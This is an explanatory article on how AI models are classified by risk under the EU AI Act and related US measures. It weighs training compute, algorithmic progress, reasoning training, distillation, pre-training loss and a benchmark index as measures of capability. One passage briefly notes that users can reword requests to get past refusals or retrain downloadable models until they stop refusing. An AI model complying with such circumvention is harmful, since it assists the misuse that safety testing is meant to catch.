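# Regulating AI models by risk: methods of assessment beyond training compute

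## What it means to regulate AI models by risk

Under risk-based regulation, the legal duties on a product or activity grow with its expected harm, which combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths has the same expected harm as one certain death, although a legislature may reasonably worry more about the first. Applied to AI, this approach spares most software from paperwork and concentrates tests, inspections and fines on the few products that could do serious damage.

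The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission, the EU executive body that enforces part of the Act, describes four levels of risk on its *AI Act* page. The highest level covers nine practices that the Act bans, such as social scoring. The second covers high-risk systems, which carry heavy duties. The third includes products like chatbots, whose makers mainly have to tell people that they are dealing with a machine. The Act places no duties on the lowest level, which covers everything else. The Commission cites an estimate from the drafting period that this level would include 85% of AI systems.

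### Regulating the use or regulating the model

Those four levels sort AI by what people use it for. The Act's third annex lists eight sensitive areas, including employment, education, law enforcement and border control, with specific uses under each. Software that sorts job applications or scores people for credit is high-risk. Before such a product goes on sale, the provider (the company that develops it and sells it under its own name) must manage risks, keep logs, check the quality of its data and provide for human oversight. Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a summary of the Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk before anyone has used it, and having a human make the final decision does not exempt it.

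Most of these duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed them. According to the National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in the eight areas, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, machinery and toys.

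Sorting by use works badly for a model with no particular use. The Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into many products. Its developer may not know whether a customer will turn it into a tutor or a tool for probing computer networks. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* compares a high-risk system to a supersonic aircraft and a powerful general-purpose model to a jet engine, which could be fitted to a civilian or a military machine. The article's example is Claude Mythos, a model from the US company Anthropic. Its skill at finding security holes seems to come from its general skill at reading and changing software, so it could have developed without anyone intending to build a hacking tool.

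So the Act also regulates models directly, whatever their eventual use. Both sets of rules can apply to one product. If a firm builds a hiring tool on another developer's model, the firm is responsible for the tool and the developer for the model. (Some US state laws place duties on the developer as a company.) Regulating models has the opposite weakness to regulating uses, because a single classification has to cover both harmless uses of a model, such as a spelling checker, and dangerous ones, such as an automated attack.

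### Two jobs for a threshold

Whatever a law regulates, it needs a threshold, which can serve as a first filter or as a trigger. A first filter is an easy measurement used to choose what gets closer examination, and a trigger is a finding that sets off a consequence. In airport security, the metal detector is a first filter. Every passenger walks through it, and a beep means only that an officer will search that person by hand. If the officer finds a knife, that finding is the trigger for taking it away.

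A first filter can produce some false alarms without much harm, but misses are more serious. At an airport, a belt buckle that sets off the metal detector delays the passenger by a minute, whereas no one goes on to search a passenger whose ceramic blade passes undetected. A filter's threshold should therefore be low enough to make misses rare, as far as the budget for hand searches allows. A trigger needs to be more accurate in avoiding both kinds of error, because its result takes effect without a further check. For AI models, the result might be a duty to report to a regulator, guard the model more closely against theft, or delay its release.

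Much of the argument over how to measure AI risk is easier to resolve once it is clear what a proposed measure is for. A number that cannot prove a model is dangerous may still work well for deciding which developers to examine more closely.

### Where along the way to measure

Harm from a model comes at the end of a chain, and a regulator can measure any point along it. In an attack on a hospital's computers, for example, a developer first uses data and computation to train a model (inputs). The trained model can find flaws in software (capability). When someone asks it to break into a hospital network, it either helps or refuses (behaviour). Some people have access to the model, and a few of them have bad intentions (use). Finally, the hospital's systems go down (harm).

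Some invented numbers show what each measurement buys. Suppose a model trained above a certain scale has a one-in-two chance of being able to find serious flaws, that an able model has a one-in-five chance of complying with a malicious request, and that a compliant one has a one-in-ten chance of reaching an attacker who succeeds with it. A regulator who knows only the scale of training would put the chance of harm by this route at

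1/2 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1%.

If tests then show that the model has the ability, the first factor becomes 1 and the estimate rises to 2%. If further tests show that it also complies, the estimate rises to 10%. Each later measurement replaces a guess with something closer to a fact, but a regulator who waits until no guesses remain can act only after the hospital is offline.

Early measurements therefore give more notice and usually cost less. A company has to reserve computing power long before a large training run, so it can estimate the total before the run begins, as the European Commission expects providers to do. Capability tests require a model and people who know how to test it. Tested behaviour can also change, because a user may find a wording that gets around a refusal or retrain a downloadable model until it stops refusing. Little information about use exists before release. In *Recital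 111* of the AI Act's preamble, the legislators accept that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better once it is on the market. This is a problem for any scheme that relies on assessment before release, and a good reason to measure at more than one point.

### How the AI Act classifies models

The Act has a special class for the most powerful general-purpose models, those "with systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* page defines systemic risk as risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because of the models' reach (how many people or businesses use them) or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most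 advanced models.

That second definition compares a model with its competitors rather than with a fixed level of danger. A new model that equalled the leading ones would qualify even if they were all harmless, while a dangerous model might fall outside the definition because it lagged slightly behind them. The Act's drafters presumably assumed that the leading models are the ones to worry about, which is sensible but could be wrong.

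There are two ways into the class, which the European Commission's *Article 51* page sets out:

- The model has high-impact capabilities, on the evidence of "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks" (a benchmark is a standard test that allows comparison between models).
- The Commission decides that the model has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact. It can act on its own initiative or after a formal warning from its scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

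Article 51 names no benchmark and gives no passing score. It supplies a shortcut instead. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is a floating-point operation, a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of such steps in training is the model's training compute; 10^25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. The Commission must revise the threshold when necessary to keep up with technical progress, and it can add benchmarks and indicators. (A much lower figure, 10^23 FLOP, serves in the Commission's guidelines as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose in the first place, provided that it can generate language, or images or video from text.)

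Formally, the first condition for classification is a model's capability, and compute is only one kind of evidence for it. In practice, compute is almost the only evidence used. The European Commission's *General FAQ* calls this condition the "compute threshold condition", and the Commission does not expect providers to notify it of a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP unless it has already designated that model. The Commission and its experts are responsible for identifying sufficiently capable models that fall below the threshold.

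When they assess models below the threshold, they use a list in the Act's thirteenth annex. Prighter's *Annex XIII* gives the first criteria as the number of parameters (the adjustable values that training sets), the size or quality of the training data, the training compute, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The remaining criteria are evaluations of capability, including how autonomously the model can work and which tools it can use, and the number of business and end users. A model is presumed to have high impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The list covers mostly the input end of the chain from inputs to harm, with some criteria on capability and use and none on behaviour. It doesn't include whether the model refuses dangerous requests or how many incidents have already happened.

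### Contesting the classification

A provider can contest the legal presumption that its model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Article 52* page explains how. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold, which may well be before training starts. With the notification, it may send arguments that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The most direct argument is that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, which the provider must support with evidence. The Commission may also consider evidence that arrives later, which matters if the company filed its arguments before the model existed.

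A provider generally cannot remove its model from the systemic-risk class by pointing to its safeguards, because in the European Commission's view they may make a systemic risk acceptable without removing it. The provider has to show that the model would present no systemic risk even with the safeguards off. This is consistent with the annex, which does not list behaviour among its criteria. There is also a practical case for this approach, since safeguards can fail and a company that could use them to leave the class would no longer have to keep testing them.

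Crossing the 10^25 FLOP threshold triggers the extra duties immediately. They end only from the moment the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, and they continue if it rejects them. If the threshold were purely a first filter, crossing it would lead to an examination, and no extra duties would apply until that was over.

Removing the systemic-risk label takes longer for a model that the Commission has designated on the annex criteria. The provider must wait at least six months after the decision to ask for a reassessment, and must give new and detailed reasons that have arisen since then. If the Commission refuses, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date.

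### What follows from the label

Every provider of a general-purpose model must document the model, inform companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties unless their model has systemic risk. According to the European Commission's summary, providers of models with systemic risk have four more duties. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it do harm. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it against theft and intrusion. The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* lists the large-scale harms in question: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of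 control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A provider can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice or by proving that another method works as well.

The duties have applied since August 2025, but models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office (the European Commission's unit for this work) has been able to demand information and access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or have a model withdrawn, according to the Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered safety, security and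 independent outside evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients.

There is less public evidence of the Commission using its power to designate models on capability. In remarks that Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reported in 2025, the Commission cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as proof that a company can reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and noted that the AI Office can designate models on capability. But the Commission names no model designated this way on its pages about classification, procedure and enforcement. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*, reported from an internal document that the Commission had given the detailed criteria for designation a lower priority in its work for the year. The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement* reported the appointment of the scientific panel's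 60 members in June 2026, with the classification of models among their subjects.

Some of the groundwork for measures other than compute already exists. In October 2025 the Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's in-house science service, released six studies by outside experts it had brought together between September 2024 and June 2025. The studies cover compute thresholds, how to tell whether a model is general-purpose, when a modified model counts as a new one, how to identify high-impact capabilities, what safety benchmarks can reveal about systemic risk, and a model's reach, or number of users. The work informed the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, but the proposals are the experts' own. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) carries the JRC's notice that the contents do not necessarily reflect the Commission's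 position.

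## Training compute as a first filter

A developer can estimate a model's training compute from two numbers, the size of the model and the amount of text it learns from. For an ordinary language model the rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 comes from counting steps of arithmetic. To predict the next token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as many steps, so the total is two plus four.

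Take a model with 70 billion parameters that trains on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. Training a model with 405 billion parameters on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10^25, more than three times the threshold.

The other way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and the length of the run. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100, an AI chip that can do 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, training the larger model would take 16,000 such chips twelve weeks. Real runs take longer because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so the estimate must also account for the share of their top speed that the chips reached.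 Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, the compute study in the Joint Research Centre's collection, recommend that providers report both estimates. A large gap between the two would be a reason to question the figures.

Neither method settles which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out post-training, the later stages that make it useful and better at particular tasks. When they wrote, fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) usually added about 1% to the total, and companies repeat it so often that measuring every version again would be a burden. The AI Act's preamble also counts fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data, which is training text that other models write. Erben and colleagues also start from a broad count and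 allow exclusions on stated criteria, but they warn that no standard method exists across different kinds of model. For most purposes an error of 20% hardly matters, since the largest training runs have been growing about fourfold a year, but it could determine whether a model estimated at 9 × 10^24 operations passes the AI Act's threshold of 10^25.

### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler's argument rests on scaling laws, which describe how models improve as training grows. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on tasks. More capable models can do more damage, partly because people can misuse them for harder things and partly because more people rely on them. Compute is therefore linked to risk only through three imperfect steps, and Heim and Koessler call it a very crude proxy for risk. As an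 invented example, if each step had a correlation of 0.8 (where 1 is a perfect match), then in a simple chain the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

Heim and Koessler's other arguments for using compute are practical. Compute is easy to calculate, and a company can estimate it before training starts, in time to set up strong security before there is a model to steal. It is also hard to game, because with a given set of methods, a developer who uses less compute gets a worse model. By contrast, a developer might lower a model's score on a particular benchmark without giving up much ability. Outsiders can check the figure, because a company that rents out computing power can see how much a customer uses without seeing the customer's code or data. Finally, a high threshold spares universities and most small firms, because training runs that use more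 compute cost more. At 2024 rental prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a final training run cost about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

Some of these advantages are smaller in practice. Erben and colleagues estimate that a developer becomes reasonably certain of crossing the compute threshold only one to three weeks before the final pre-training run, when there is no model to test. They suggest an initial notice once the developer has allocated its computing power, a fuller one after training and another when the model is final. To find undeclared runs, they propose that cloud companies identify their largest customers, much as banks do, and that regulators keep a register of big computing clusters and protect whistleblowers. It is unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority for the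 cloud checks. They also propose investigating models that perform suspiciously well for their reported compute, although a model could also perform that well because its developer is unusually efficient.

Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should generally serve only as a first filter. Because it is a crude measure, it should trigger cheap and reversible duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model. The test results should then determine which safeguards are necessary. They would allow a few precautions based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other fields also use first filters. The US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, first checks whether a contaminant's concentration has passed a set level, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it has.

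### The American line at 10^26

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, used compute roughly as Heim and Koessler recommend. A company developing a model with more than 10^26 training operations had to notify the US government, report how it protected the model's weights (the parameters, which a thief could copy) and share the results of red-teaming (adversarial testing). For models that use biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (July 2024), a policy paper from a company that sells AI models, noted that few existing models were known to reach the American or the European threshold. The order's threshold therefore applied mostly to the next generation of models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

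California's legislature adopted the same threshold in 2024 in SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* describes the bill as covering models above 10^26 operations and $100 million, plus modified versions in which someone else had invested at least $10 million. On Heim and Koessler's estimate, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, so the cost condition was slightly stricter than the compute condition and would have become stricter still as chips got cheaper. The bill would have placed heavier requirements on developers than the federal order did, including safeguards against catastrophic harm, overseen by a new state board.

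Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally or more dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or uses sensitive data, yet applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large model. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he wanted rules based on evidence of what AI systems can do.

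The complaint about small models is an objection to using compute as a measure. The complaint about settings would apply even to a law that used a perfect test of capability, because it is an objection to regulating models at all.

### Hooker and Cohere

Sara Hooker, then the head of Cohere's research lab, had criticized the measure itself that July. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her calling hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly.

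Cohere's paper, which draws on Hooker's essay, lists factors that affect risk but that a count of operations leaves out. A model may learn from toxic or sensitive data. A tool that searches a historical archive can do less harm than one that summarises hospital notes, even if both use the same model. Developers can also train a model to behave more safely. The paper compares a compute threshold to judging the danger of electricity by its wattage, regardless of whether it runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. It warns that companies would game the threshold, for example by keeping the share of biological data low enough to avoid the 10^23 limit.

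Its most striking evidence is a list of small models that outperform large ones. Llama-3, with 8 billion parameters, beats Falcon, with 180 billion, and the 8-billion-parameter Aya 23 beats BLOOM, with 176 billion. But these figures give only the models' size, and training compute also depends on the amount of training text. By the formula above, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, as much as a 180-billion-parameter model trained on about 670 billion tokens. The comparison shows that size is a bad guide to performance, but it is weaker evidence about compute.

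Aya 23 is one of Cohere's own models, and the company has a commercial interest in where governments set such thresholds, though it isn't obvious which rules would benefit it. A firm that builds smaller models would avoid scrutiny under a compute threshold, but might not under the paper's suggested alternative, which is to examine the models that score in the top percentiles on regularly updated benchmarks.

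### Better algorithms

The most predictable failure is that developers keep learning to do more with less. Suppose the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year. An ability that took 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when Biden issued the order, would by October 2026 take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 = 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

A developer could then match the future models that the American order was meant to cover with little more than a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption.

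Threefold is close to the published estimates. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an online essay revised in February 2026, brings three of them together. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that the compute needed for a set level of performance halves about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year. Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 from the prices of open models, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4. The spread looks small but compounds quickly:

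| Time since an ability took 10^26 FLOP | At 2.8× a year | At 3× a year | At 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| 2 years | 1.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 years | 4.4 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 1.6 × 10^24 |

Hardware is also getting cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. If both trends hold for three years, an ability that cost $70 million in computing power would cost about $1 million.

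A single yearly rate is a simplification, though. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help mainly in large training runs. In Davidson's made-up example, a new model design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. If that pattern is common, small developers gain less from each discovery than the leading companies do, and the table may overstate how quickly abilities that once required compute above a threshold become achievable below it.

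### Reasoning training

In a 2025 article written with Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, Epoch AI wrote that the same amount of compute now produces very different levels of ability depending on how the developer uses it. This is harder for a regulator to handle than an efficiency gain that applies equally to all developers, which could be offset by lowering the compute threshold on a schedule.

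The clearest case is reasoning training, a kind of post-training that teaches a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which the company probably built by adding such training to GPT-4o. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard competition mathematics. The extra training probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have barely raised the scores.

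Total training compute does not reflect how a developer divides it between pre-training and reasoning training. Suppose one developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training and 0.9 × 10^24 for reasoning, while another uses 1.1 × 10^25 for pre-training alone. The first developer's model would be much better at mathematics, but only the second's would exceed the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk.

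Part of the problem may shrink as companies devote more compute to reasoning training. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. Erben and colleagues already put post-training at about 20% of the compute budget for R1, a reasoning model from DeepSeek. A count that includes post-training would capture this growth. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training is weaker now because it would miss it.

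For a while, ranking models by training compute did not even match ranking them by ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that OpenAI very likely trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because it had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI thought GPT-6 would probably return to the usual pattern of newer models using more compute.

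### Distillation and better data

Some other uses of compute may not be counted at all. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example cited by Epoch AI, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the compute. According to Epoch AI, policies typically count only the compute used to train the student. If a teacher took 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a student took 5 × 10^24, the student would count as a minor model even though it learned from a major one. Distillation is common because small models are cheaper to run, and Meta used it to make the smaller Llama 4 models.

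Better data has a similar effect. Cohere cites research in which developers got a better model from the same compute by removing duplicates and low-quality text. A stronger model can also write the training text. For Microsoft's phi-4, producing synthetic data took about a quarter of the pre-training budget, which the EU's method would count but the American order's would not. Neither method covers all the newer forms of synthetic data. The developers of the Chinese model Kimi K2 used models to generate practice environments with tasks, tools and marking schemes. Developers also train reward models, which grade another model's answers during post-training, and regulators' counts leave these out too.

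Erben and colleagues warn that any precise definition of what counts as training compute gives developers a reason to design training so that the most compute-intensive part falls outside it. Their broad starting definition reduces that incentive but leads to more arguments about individual cases.

### Tools and computation at the time of use

A model can also become more capable after training if a developer connects it to tools such as a web browser, a database or a program that runs code. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which provides Anthropic's Claude model with tools that make it a much more capable programmer without further training. Epoch AI also found that OpenAI's o3 model did significantly better with tools than without them.

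Users can get more from a model by paying for more computation each time they use it, so that it reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this threatens the whole approach, since enough computation at the time of use could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. There are limits. Extra computation stops helping at some point unless researchers find ways to use it, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might waste most of a 100,000-fold increase. But a regulator cannot simply add this computation to the total, because it depends on the customer and on the day. One user might ask the model for a recipe and another might run it for a week on a single piece of software, and the training compute would be the same for both. (The possible legal responses belong with the question of when to reassess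 a model.)

### Loss since early 2026

The estimates of algorithmic progress in the table describe the years before 2026, and there are signs that progress has since sped up. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pre-training loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports the loss as log-perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next token in text held back from its training, in this case OpenAI's own code. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct next token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

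*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fits two straight lines to these figures. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. The drop in loss from GPT-4 to the mathematical model would have taken almost seven years at the old rate, but takes one year at the new rate.

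How much this weakens compute thresholds depends on the cause, since a threshold would register a fall in loss that came from more compute. OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, with automated research playing a smaller part. By contrast, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (Rodriguez) describes a METR review that ruled out more computing power as the source of a similar speed-up at Anthropic. METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Neither finding converts directly into a new column for the table, but a threefold yearly fall now looks more like a cautious assumption than an alarming one.

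The OpenAI series has few recent points, and the philosopher Toby Ord has raised the concern that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, from the newsletter thezvi, treats this as doubtful but possible, because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens during the series and used a small test set.

Pachocki published in order to propose loss as a basis for common limits on development. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements in pre-training algorithms, which compute does not measure. But it can miss the effects of reasoning training. By OpenAI's figures, loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later, although reasoning training had transformed what the models could do. Losses are also hard to compare between companies, which use different test data and tokens.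 Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 model with OpenAI's, at 0.819, only because it used the same tokens and had access to OpenAI's test set.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and called loss an excellent research tool, but said it has drawbacks that any complete scheme of limits would have to address. Loss is also difficult to use as a first filter because, although a company can forecast it before training, outsiders have nothing like a cloud bill to check the forecast against.

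### How many models cross the lines

Most leading developers do not disclose their training compute, so nobody outside the companies can say exactly how many models are now above 10^25 or 10^26. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median projections of 165 models above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028, with the counts rising by more each year.

Erben and colleagues thought in 2025 that the European threshold already caught too many models, including older ones that probably posed no systemic risk. They advised reviewing it twice a year and raising it to 10^26 so that regulators could concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Another option they gave was to tie the threshold to the largest known training run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The compute used in the largest runs grows fourfold a year, so a fixed threshold that starts level with them is 64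 times too low to match them after three years.

A fixed threshold therefore produces both false alarms and misses. As developers use more compute, unremarkable models exceed it, and as methods improve, capable models can stay below it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, and lowering it does the opposite, so the right choice depends on what the regulator wants to find. A regulator that wants to see what is coming next should raise the threshold to keep pace with the leading models. If it wants to catch every model with a particular dangerous ability, it should lower the threshold as that ability takes less compute to achieve.

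The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which fits the first aim. The second aim also matters, because a model that can break into a hospital network is still dangerous after a better one appears. It may become less dangerous if hospitals improve their defences, which is why Erben and colleagues count society's adaptation as a reason to let a threshold rise.

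### How much error a filter can bear

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of these failures but think the thresholds are still useful. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes them as "simple and clean, albeit imprecise", a way to select models for closer attention. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the evidence a rule needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If crossing the threshold means that a company must register its model, a false alarm produces some unnecessary paperwork, while the government learns much more about who is building what. A rule that stopped companies from releasing models would need far better evidence. The paper adds that compute and cost may be the only workable measures until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. Heim and Koessler made the same reply to Hooker, whose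 essay they thought paid too little attention to what the thresholds are for and how existing laws use them.

This is a good answer to the problem of false alarms, at least where the duties are light. It fits the revoked US executive order better than the AI Act, which imposes extra duties as soon as a model crosses the threshold, and it fits SB 1047 least well.

Using training compute as a first filter does little to catch risky models below the threshold, because they get no closer examination. Epoch AI expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where companies use the most compute, so the leading models will probably continue to exceed any sensible threshold. The filter is more likely to miss models slightly behind them, such as a distilled model or an efficiently trained new model with an ability that was new and alarming two years earlier. Erben and colleagues respond that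 the European threshold need not be perfect, because the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. But the Commission would first have to notice the model through something other than its training compute.

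## Measuring general capability with a benchmark index

Regulators can find capable models below a compute threshold by testing them, and the AI Act lets the Commission rely on benchmarks for this. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of tasks, so researchers combine scores from several into a capability index, one number for a model's general ability. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) designed such an index for the Act in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, part of the Joint Research Centre (JRC) collection.

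### Building the index

The first step is to choose the benchmarks. Hobbhahn and colleagues want ones that researchers generally accept and that together cover varied skills. A benchmark should cost no more than about $1,000 to run, and one skilled person should be able to set it up and run it within three days. If companies are to test their own models, the questions have to be public, which makes it easier for them to leak into training data. The suggested basket has six benchmarks:

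- MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge with ten answer options per question
- GPQA-diamond, science questions that can take an expert more than half an hour
- MATH-level-5, the hardest level of a collection of mathematics problems
- HumanEval, a set of fairly simple programming tasks
- 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, which tests models as coding agents that work with tools
- a light version of MLE-bench, which tests them as machine-learning engineers

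The worked example in the study uses only the first four, with scores for 33 models.

Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard statistical method, then combines the four scores into one. With only two benchmarks, you could plot each model as a dot, with one score on each axis. If models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, the dots form a long, narrow cloud that slopes upwards. PCA finds the line that runs along the length of the cloud, and a model's position on that line is its score on the first principal component. The second component is at right angles to the first and captures what the first leaves out, such as being better at mathematics than at programming. With four benchmarks, the cloud has four dimensions and can't be drawn, but a computer can still find its longest direction.

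Before doing this, Hobbhahn and colleagues standardise the scores by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its spread, so that a benchmark doesn't count for more just because its scores vary more.

The first component accounts for 69% of the variation between the 33 models, the second for 18% and the third for 6%. If the four benchmarks were unrelated, each component would account for about 25%, so the common pattern is strong but not overwhelming. If every pair of benchmarks had the same correlation r, the first component's share would be (1 + 3r)/4, and a share of 69% would mean a correlation of about 0.59. With a correlation of that size, a model can easily be good at one thing and mediocre at another.

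The result is an equation that anyone can apply to a new model, with each benchmark score written as a fraction between 0 and 1:

score = 2.60K + 3.27S + 2.30M + 1.98P − 5.25

Here K is the model's result on MMLU-Pro, S on GPQA-diamond, M on MATH-level-5 and P on HumanEval.

The constant at the end gives an average model a score of zero. GPQA-diamond has the largest weight mainly because the models' scores on it are closer together, so each point counts for more. After standardisation, the four benchmarks contribute almost equally, between 23% and 26% each.

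Here is the sum for OpenAI's GPT-4o and for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from Meta:

| | Weight | GPT-4o's score | Weighted | Llama's score | Weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 2.60 | 0.735 | 1.911 | 0.732 | 1.903 |
| GPQA-diamond | 3.27 | 0.439 | 1.436 | 0.359 | 1.174 |
| MATH-level-5 | 2.30 | 0.476 | 1.095 | 0.452 | 1.040 |
| HumanEval | 1.98 | 0.902 | 1.786 | 0.829 | 1.641 |
| Constant | | | −5.250 | | −5.250 |
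| Total | | | 0.978 | | 0.508 |

With unrounded weights the totals are 0.993 and 0.523.

### Where to put the threshold

The last step is to compare the total with a reference model's total. Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o, which gives a threshold of 0.99, and Llama scores well below it. Yet training a model of Llama's size can take more than three times the compute at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities. Replacing compute with an index would therefore change which companies have the extra duties, even among developers of well-known models.

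Hobbhahn and colleagues use GPT-4o as the reference model only for illustration. They call the choice arbitrary and name OpenAI's o1 or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 as more realistic references for July 2025. The choice matters a great deal, because nine of the 33 models score at least as high as GPT-4o, but only two score at least as high as o1-preview. PCA can rank models, but it can't determine how far behind the leaders a model must be before the public no longer needs extra protection from it. Hobbhahn and colleagues leave that decision to the enforcement authority, along with whether their index is a suitable legal test.

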